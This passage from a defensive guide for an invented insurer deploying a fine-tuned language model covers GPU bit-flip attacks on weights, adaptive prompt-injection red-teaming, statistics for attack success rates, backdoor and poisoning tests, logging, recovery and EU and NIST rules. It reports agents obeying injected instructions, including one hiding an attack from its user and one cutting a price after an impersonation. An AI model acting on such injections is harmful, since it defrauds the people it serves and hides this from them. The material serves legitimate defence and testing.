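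The company also needs a maximum length for each request. With the cache sizes assumed above, three requests of 100,000 tokens would fill 74 of the 84 GB available, and other users would have to wait. An example configuration from Red Hat limits the prompt and answer together to 16,384 tokens. A limit set too low will cut off some answers to legitimate requests or reject long medical reports, so the insurer should base it on the prompt and answer lengths in its own traffic.

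A single request can multiply the server's work, because vLLM by default allows it to generate up to 16,384 alternative answers, which is 6.6% of the insurer's normal daily total. The guide suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services, but the insurer can set it to 1. Token limits also don't catch files that expand when the server opens them, which can grow from a few hundred bytes to hundreds of gigabytes in memory. vLLM therefore has separate size limits for pictures, sound and other non-text input, which the company should leave switched on.

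### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Opening the same rows of memory thousands of times within milliseconds can disturb the charge in a nearby row and flip a bit there. Researchers had used this technique, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for years before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate Nvidia graphics card.

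The researchers produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 and tried four of them on five image-recognition models. A single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Each weight took up 16 bits, five of which held its exponent. Changing the highest of these five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes 655 and swamps the numbers around it. Two of the four flips changed less important bits and did almost no harm.

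Lin and colleagues didn't test language models, but these are probably no safer than the models they did test. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with its highest exponent bit in the same position as in the format tested, and flipping that bit changes a value by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

The attack worked only when the attacker's program shared the GPU with the victim's model and error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the memory. SecurityWeek reported that Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended ECC to customers.

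ECC is no longer enough on such cards. *GPUThor* (2026) describes a much stronger attack that produced 387 double-bit flips, which ECC can't correct, and two triple-bit flips, which ECC miscorrected without raising an alarm. On four workstation cards, the attack gave an ordinary program full control of the machine with ECC switched on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

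Another barrier, the IOMMU, restricts which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach. It helps against some of these attacks, but ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) describes one that bypasses it.

Researchers found that most of the 25 GPUs they tested with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable, but they couldn't compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, but they don't rule out that better attacks would work. The most reliable protection is to let nobody else's programs run on the GPU, because someone who can only send prompts can't hammer its memory in this way. Confidential computing also reserves whole GPUs for one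 customer, which prevents the sharing that GPUHammer needs.

The company should also check the weights for changes while the model is running. Verifying the model file's signature before loading doesn't detect later changes to the copy in GPU memory, so the server should compute a checksum of that copy after loading and recheck it regularly. Lin and colleagues list checksums among the defences other researchers have proposed. A GPU that reads 1 TB a second could read the insurer's 60 GB of weights in 0.06 seconds, so checking once a minute would take 0.1% of its time. If the insurer's staff made all their requests in an eight-hour day, a corrupted weight could affect about 520 answers before the next check, after which the server could reload the model. An intruder who controls the machine could fake the checksum result, so the insurer should also send a few fixed test questions from outside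 and compare the answers.

### A layout for the insurer

The invented insurer could arrange its servers as follows:

1. Applications send their prompts to a gateway, which forwards them only to the chat endpoint. The gateway sets the maximum length and the cache salt itself, whatever the request contains, and groups and pads the tokens of the answer. It is separate from the gateway that checks tool calls.
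2. The gateway authenticates every user, through the company login for staff and the policy account for customers, and counts each user's tokens.
3. The inference servers are on a private network without internet access. They accept prompts only from the gateway, and the GPU workers exchange messages on a network of their own. Applications upload pictures as files, because a server that fetches pictures from web addresses can be tricked into opening internal ones.
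4. The staff and customer versions run on different servers, and each user has a separate salt. No other programs run on those GPUs.
5. The servers load the weights from storage that they can read but not change, and they run the checks described above. Development mode and the loading of new adapters during service stay off. Only the server's own account can write to its folders of temporary files, because vLLM loads some of these without checking them and they can contain code.

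Separate servers are the most expensive part of this layout, since each version needs its own 60 GB copy of the weights in GPU memory and some capacity will sit idle at night. If the insurer can't afford that at first, it can run both versions on one server with separate salts, but a flaw in that server would expose staff prompts to an attack through the customer chatbot. The gateway needs as much protection as the servers behind it, because it reads every prompt unencrypted and holds the key it uses to make the salts.

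## How can a company find out whether its defences work?

A company can find out whether its defences work by attacking them, but the result depends as much on the attacker as on the defence. Many tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, which makes protection look better than it is. Developers may have trained the model on those attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign, against attackers who adapted their methods to each defence. The attackers got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

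### Tests in which the attacker adapts

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of attack affects a test's result. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained against models learning to resist it. None of the human-written injections from a 2025 competition worked on GPT-5.6 when OpenAI replayed them. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded when the attacker model wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario. In tests with especially strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted only about 50% to 89% of attacks.

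In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested models against 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in all 100 scenarios when the agents ran on weaker Gemini models. When the agents ran on Argon itself, it resisted 150 tries in 87 scenarios and all 320 tries in 66 scenarios. Three leading open-weight models resisted 150 tries in only one to five scenarios.

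The team had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. The agents also had to trigger only an unrelated, harmless tool call, and a model might be less likely to make a harmful one. Even so, the invented insurer should expect little resistance from an open-weight base model until it has trained the model against injection. It should also repeat its tests when stronger attacker models come out, even if its own model hasn't changed.

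Some controls outside the model have done well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports a 2026 test of nine defence set-ups in which every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter because a program can easily search for a known secret. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have also tested controls like CaMeL mostly against fixed attacks.

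### How to read a test result

Suppose the insurer tries 300 injections and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

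The limit matters because attackers can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

At 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of about 63%.

The same caution applies to a perfect score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the success rate in similar ones could still be as high as 2.3% (our calculation).

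Attempts are often not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Some requests are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts at a hard one may keep failing. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%.

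Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this variation when they predict the success rate for *N* attempts from a smaller test with *n*:

success within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests are hard to attack, and the tester estimates it from the number of successes on each request. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. By arithmetic, Opus 4.5's results for 10 and 100 attempts imply an α of about 0.25 and a success rate of about 79% for 1,000 attempts. This estimate is rough because Feng and colleagues studied jailbreaks rather than injections.

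Attackers who learn from failure can do better than attackers whose tries are independent. In attacks on Argon, 87 scenarios withstood 150 tries and 66 withstood 320. If every try had had the same chance of success, about 74 would have withstood 320.

Near-copies of one attack also aren't independent tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found 63 almost identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. So testing 300 variations on one template may reveal little more than testing a handful.

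Published attack success rates may also measure different things. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers have a 20.0% chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figure of under 4% is an average per attempt, so the two don't conflict.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate harmful requests into less common languages. A program that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a language model that scored the content counted 2.7%. On one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 answers were only translations of the request back into English. A person at the insurer should therefore read a sample of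 the answers its judge marked as successes and a sample of those it marked as failures.

### A test plan for each release

The insurer could run these checks before every release:

| Check | What to do | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | Scan for triggers, compare the weights with the admitted base, and vary the date, company name and temperature | A finding without an innocent explanation |
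| Memorisation | Compare planted marker strings with similar strings kept out of training | Planted strings that score clearly higher |
| Prompt injection | Attack through every tool and type of document, with the outer controls off and then on | Any unauthorised payment or access with the controls on |
| Wrongful refusals | Ask harmless questions about arson, injuries and fraud | More refusals than the limit set beforehand |
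| Ordinary quality | Have claims staff compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which | Clearly worse answers |

To make marker strings, the insurer could write 1,000 fictitious policy notes that each end in a random number. It would plant half of them in the training data, some once and others two, four or eight times. After training, it compares the probabilities the model gives to the planted and unplanted numbers. If the model hasn't memorised the notes, about 5% of the planted numbers should rank in the top 5% of the whole set. If only those planted eight times rank unusually high, the insurer should look for real passages that appear about eight times in the training data. It should tell as few people as possible which notes are markers, because a training team that recognised them could remove them.

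A company needs to test each tool separately for prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

Measuring wrongful refusals also requires a large sample. To support a limit of 0.05%, the insurer would have to ask about 6,000 harmless questions and see no refusals. It can draw these questions from its own traffic.

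The insurer should repeat the whole plan after each fine-tuning run, since further training can weaken refusals or revive a backdoor. It should also keep some attacks out of training and use them for testing, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half.

### What human and automated red teams find

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. In 2025, people still found attacks that automated tests missed. Human testers in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and found successful attacks on all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A few skilled people seem to have influenced the results disproportionately, so the size of a red team is a poor guide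 to its quality.

By 2026, automated attackers had become better at searching for wording that works. GPT-Red succeeded in far more of the competition's scenarios than the human testers had, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. It also posed as a trusted administrator to a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. But OpenAI had chosen the goals and given GPT-Red a simulation to practise on. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

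The insurer should therefore use both human testers and an automated attacker. Claims staff and fraud investigators know which false details would pass unnoticed, so they should choose the goals, such as adding £400 to a bill. The automated attacker can then try many wordings for each goal. Forty goals with 150 tries each would take 6,000 requests, or 2.4% of the insurer's normal daily traffic.

### What to log, and who may read it

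Tests before release can't cover everything that customers will send, so the insurer also has to monitor the model in service. For each request, it should record:

- the time, the user and the number of tokens
- the exact model and system prompt, identified by their hashes
- the documents the model read
- every tool call with its arguments, and whether the gateway allowed it

Checking only the model's final answer can miss a successful attack. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those cases, its answer also passed the judge's tests, which included hiding the attack from the user. Full logs are too long for people to read, so the insurer needs automatic alerts for events such as blocked payments, unusual outbound traffic and sudden rises in token use.

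MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, gives security teams a common vocabulary for these events. Thoughtworks (2026) describes it as a complement to MITRE ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems more broadly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics (an attacker's goals) and 84 techniques (ways to reach them) in the November 2025 version. The entries are also available in a machine-readable format that log-analysis software can import.

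Suppose a letter contains hidden instructions, the model requests an unusual payment, and the gateway blocks it. An analyst could label the letter as prompt injection and link the other two events to it, even though different systems recorded them. The team could then search for the same sequence in other claims. MITRE (2026) used this kind of mapping on OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, to find techniques that attackers depend on and defenders could therefore block. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). ATLAS doesn't detect attacks itself, so the accuracy of the labels depends on the logs and the analyst.

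Logs that hold prompts are as sensitive as the claim letters, so the insurer should keep two logs. The first records events without their text and identifies users by code instead of name. The insurer can keep it for a year or more. The second holds prompts, answers and tool arguments, encrypted and with account numbers masked. The insurer should delete these after perhaps 30 days unless an investigation needs them. Reading the second log should require a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and the system should record each access.

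Both logs should go to storage where the model's administrators can add entries but not change or delete them, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. If a language model helps review the logs, it needs the same protection as one that reads letters, because the logs contain the attackers' text.

### Recovering from a poisoned or stolen model

Suppose the insurer discovers that a supplier of worked examples planted a trigger that makes the model approve inflated bills. It should switch off the payment tool at once and return to an earlier approved model, together with the matching tokenizer, system prompt and settings. Staff should rehearse these steps in advance. The insurer should also keep an offline copy of the poisoned weights to study.

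The earlier model should be one saved before the supplier's data entered training. Testing old checkpoints with the known trigger is useful, but a checkpoint that doesn't respond may still have a backdoor, because a backdoor can become inactive and return, and the supplier may have planted a second trigger. If the base model was poisoned, none of the insurer's own checkpoints are safe, and the insurer needs a different base model.

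The insurer then uses its provenance records to find every dataset and model that contains the supplier's work, including any models distilled from the poisoned one. It uses the event log to find payments that the model proposed while it was poisoned, and has people recheck them. Finally, it retrains from the last clean checkpoint without the supplier's data and runs the full release tests, with the known trigger added.

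A stolen model requires a different response because the insurer can't get the copy back. As the Fireworks AI breaches showed, the insurer should revoke every key the thief may have used. It should also find out which checkpoint was stolen, then treat whatever the model memorised as leaked. Retraining can't undo the leak, but it can make attacks practised on the copy less reliable against the version in service. Until the model is retrained, the insurer should tighten the limits on its tools and change any fraud checks that the model could reveal.

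Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model without retraining it. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes one defence that undid a poisoning attack almost completely. But *RESTOR* (2024) cites a paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues called "Machine unlearning fails to remove data poisoning attacks", and Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the fields where attackers regularly break published methods. Unlearning can also create a new vulnerability. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes malicious requests to forget data that manipulate the model's reasoning and answers.

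Unlearning is also as hard to verify as any other way of removing a backdoor. Retraining is reliable if the company has found all the poisoned records and starts from a checkpoint that was not trained on them.

Unlearning wouldn't save the insurer much time anyway. If its 2 million letters average 400 tokens, one training pass over them takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 100 hours, so 64 of them could finish in under two hours. Unlearning makes more sense as a stopgap for a company that trained its model from scratch and would need months to retrain it, but that company should still keep the model away from tools that can do damage.

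## What do standards and laws require?

Very few laws specify how a company must secure a generative model it has trained. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, but as of December 2026 its security rules for high-risk systems will not apply for another year. Guidance from NIST, ETSI, the German government and OWASP is voluntary unless a contract makes it binding.

Data protection law already requires the invented insurer to secure the personal data in its letters, including the copies in the training environment. The insurer is presumably British, since it pays claims in pounds, so the AI Act applies to it only if it offers the system in the EU or someone there uses the model's output. If it also sells policies in Ireland through an Irish subsidiary, that subsidiary has had to follow DORA, the EU's rules on computer security in finance, since January 2025.

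### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If it keeps learning in service, the developer has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The insurer could create such a loop by retraining its model on letters the model drafted.

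The article names four kinds of attack:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components such as a downloaded base model
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks

Where appropriate, the company needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks and for flaws in the model. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but a letter with hidden instructions seems to fit the third kind. Stealing the weights presumably counts as a confidentiality attack.

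Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum scores and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will fix them. One difficulty is that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for two things. A company has to test whether its model withstands input that an attacker has altered and whether it withstands changes in ordinary input, as when a flood produces thousands of unusual insurance claims.

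The standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. If a private company's system is already in service by then, it has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Yearly retraining might count as such a change, so the insurer shouldn't rely on this exemption.

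The Omnibus also clarifies that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This helps a company that sells software with a model inside, but probably not an insurer that runs the model as its own service.

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a system built for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union gives refusal training and filters as examples of safeguards, and expects them to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A company that builds an image generator therefore has to test it for jailbreaks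 that produce such material. The insurer's model writes only text, so the ban hardly affects it.

### Is the insurer's system high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, so the same model can be high-risk in one application and not in another. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The annex also covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

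Summarising claim letters and proposing payments for repairs aren't on the list, so both versions of the insurer's model are probably outside Article 15. That would change if the insurer used the model to set health premiums or screen job applicants. A fraud score from a health claim is a borderline case if it later affects the customer's premium, because a regulator could treat it as part of risk assessment. The Act allows exceptions for listed uses that pose no significant risk, but the company must document its reasoning beforehand and register the system.

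For a high-risk use, the insurer would have the full duties of a "provider", because it built the system and put it into service under its own name. The Omnibus also requires a written agreement between the provider and whoever supplies the model, covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The insurer would therefore need an agreement with the publisher of its base model. That publisher may have no reason to sign one with a company that only downloaded the files. The insurer should try to get the agreement before training, because breaking this rule can now lead to a fine.

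### When does a modified model become the company's own?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. The duties apply only to models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that models used for research or prototyping before release are exempt.

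Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page. Providers must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Article 55 doesn't define "adequate", but providers can use an EU code of practice to show that they comply.

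Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on these duties, only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. The guidelines call this an indicative criterion, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

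The insurer's training is far below the limit. If the publisher trained the 30-billion-parameter base on 10 trillion tokens, that took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the limit is a third of that, or 6 × 10²³. One training pass over the 2 million letters takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/4,000 of the limit. Even under the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²², the insurer could make about 230 passes (arithmetic).

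A company with much more text should find out how much computation its base model's training took. Continuing to train the same model on 200 billion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²² operations, which is above the fallback limit but well below a third of the computation used to train the original. If a company does cross the limit, it has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change affects security, because training that uses far less computation than the limit can weaken refusals or plant a backdoor. The insurer therefore has to retest its model even though the law still treats someone else as the provider.

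### What NIST asks of those who train models

NIST's main document for model builders is SP 800-218A, a July 2024 supplement to its general guidance on secure software development. It is final but voluntary. It is meant for companies that produce models, build them into software or buy them, and it covers development but not running the finished system.

SP 800-218A recommends that a company training a model protect the training data, weights and settings from unauthorised access and changes, and include hostile examples in training and testing. Before training, the company should also check the data for signs of poisoning and tampering, record where it came from, and identify any data of unknown origin. For the insurer, that would include nearly everything its base model learned from. SP 800-218A doesn't prescribe tools, so the company has to choose its own. It could, for instance, use SLSA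 records to show how it made each checkpoint.

Two further NIST projects are unfinished. One is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

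NIST discussed revisions to the draft in three working sessions in April and May 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The meaning of the draft's priority levels may also change. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for the first session, included a sample recommendation to give each AI system its own traceable login. This recommendation had priority 1 on the existing scale but was only "minimal" on a proposed scale that measures how much AI changes ordinary security practice. A company can use the draft as a checklist, but the priority levels are too unsettled to base a budget on.

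The other project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. It draws on SP 800-218A and the attack taxonomy AI 100-2. NIST plans to publish an overview and four volumes between 2026 and early 2027. The volumes will cover predictive AI, generative AI, the development of secure AI systems, and agents, and the insurer would want the last three. But at the start of December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only a concept paper and an outline of the volume on predictive AI.

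That outline, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), assumes that a company already has the catalogue's standard controls for systems of moderate importance. The insurer can work on these controls now, because NIST expects most controls for AI systems to resemble those for other software.

NIST renamed both projects in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". To find new drafts, it helps to search for "Cyber SI Profile" and "COSIS" as well.

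NIST also plans to update its guidance on responding to security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunctions. NIST is considering new advice on which events in a model's lifecycle a company should log. Until NIST publishes this guidance, the insurer has to design its own logs and recovery plan.

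### ETSI, BSI and OWASP

ETSI released the European standard EN 304 223 in early 2026. It builds on the UK's voluntary code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles. It assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians, and the insurer has all three roles.

EN 304 223 covers a model's whole life, including its disposal, which most of the other documents neglect. For the insurer, that means deleting old checkpoints properly. A developer that chooses a poorly documented model or component must be able to justify the choice, and should repeat its security tests after a major update. Following the standard doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that purpose.

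Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published two guides. *Generative AI Models* (2025) is for companies and public authorities considering using such models. It covers text, image and video generators and can serve as a starting point for a risk analysis. The second guide, from November 2025, covers evasion attacks, BSI's term for jailbreaks, prompt injections and other hostile inputs to a running model.

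The second guide is mainly for developers and IT managers who run a model that somebody else trained (Paganini, 2025, *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*). It adds a checklist and worked examples of measures such as filters, isolated environments and asking the user to confirm an action. The insurer can apply all of these measures to its own model, but it needs other guidance for training it.

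OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is for people who build software around a language model. Its 2025 edition starts with prompt injection and also covers poisoning, leaked data and the supply chain. It is most useful for problems that Article 15 doesn't list, such as giving a model too many permissions, trusting its output, and letting users run up unlimited computing costs. It covers protection of the weights in much less detail.

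### Requirements without a known method

The table matches the main attacks with the most relevant requirements. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems and only from the dates above.

| Attack | AI Act | Voluntary guidance to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Article 15: data poisoning | SP 800-218A: check the data and record its origin |
| Backdoor in the base model | Article 15: model poisoning | EN 304 223: justify poorly documented components |
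| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Article 15: inputs designed to cause mistakes | BSI's guide to evasion attacks |
| Extraction of training data | Article 15: confidentiality attacks | OWASP: disclosure of sensitive information |
| Theft of the weights | Article 15: confidentiality attacks; Article 55 for systemic risk | SP 800-218A: protect the weights |
| Misuse of the model's tools | Not named | OWASP: excessive agency |
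| Overloading the server | Not named | OWASP: unbounded consumption |

The documents in the first three rows call for outcomes that no known method fully achieves. Extraction of training data is different because differential privacy can limit it, though doing so reduces the model's quality.

Article 15 allows for this because it requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" rather than perfect protection. A regulator could hardly fault the insurer just because one injection succeeded against its model, but could reasonably ask why the model was then able to change a bank account, since ordinary software can prevent that.

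The company also needs evidence that its measures work. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page suggests yes-or-no checks, including whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests. A company could pass that check with a weak test, so the insurer's report should also state how many attempts the attackers made and whether they could adapt.
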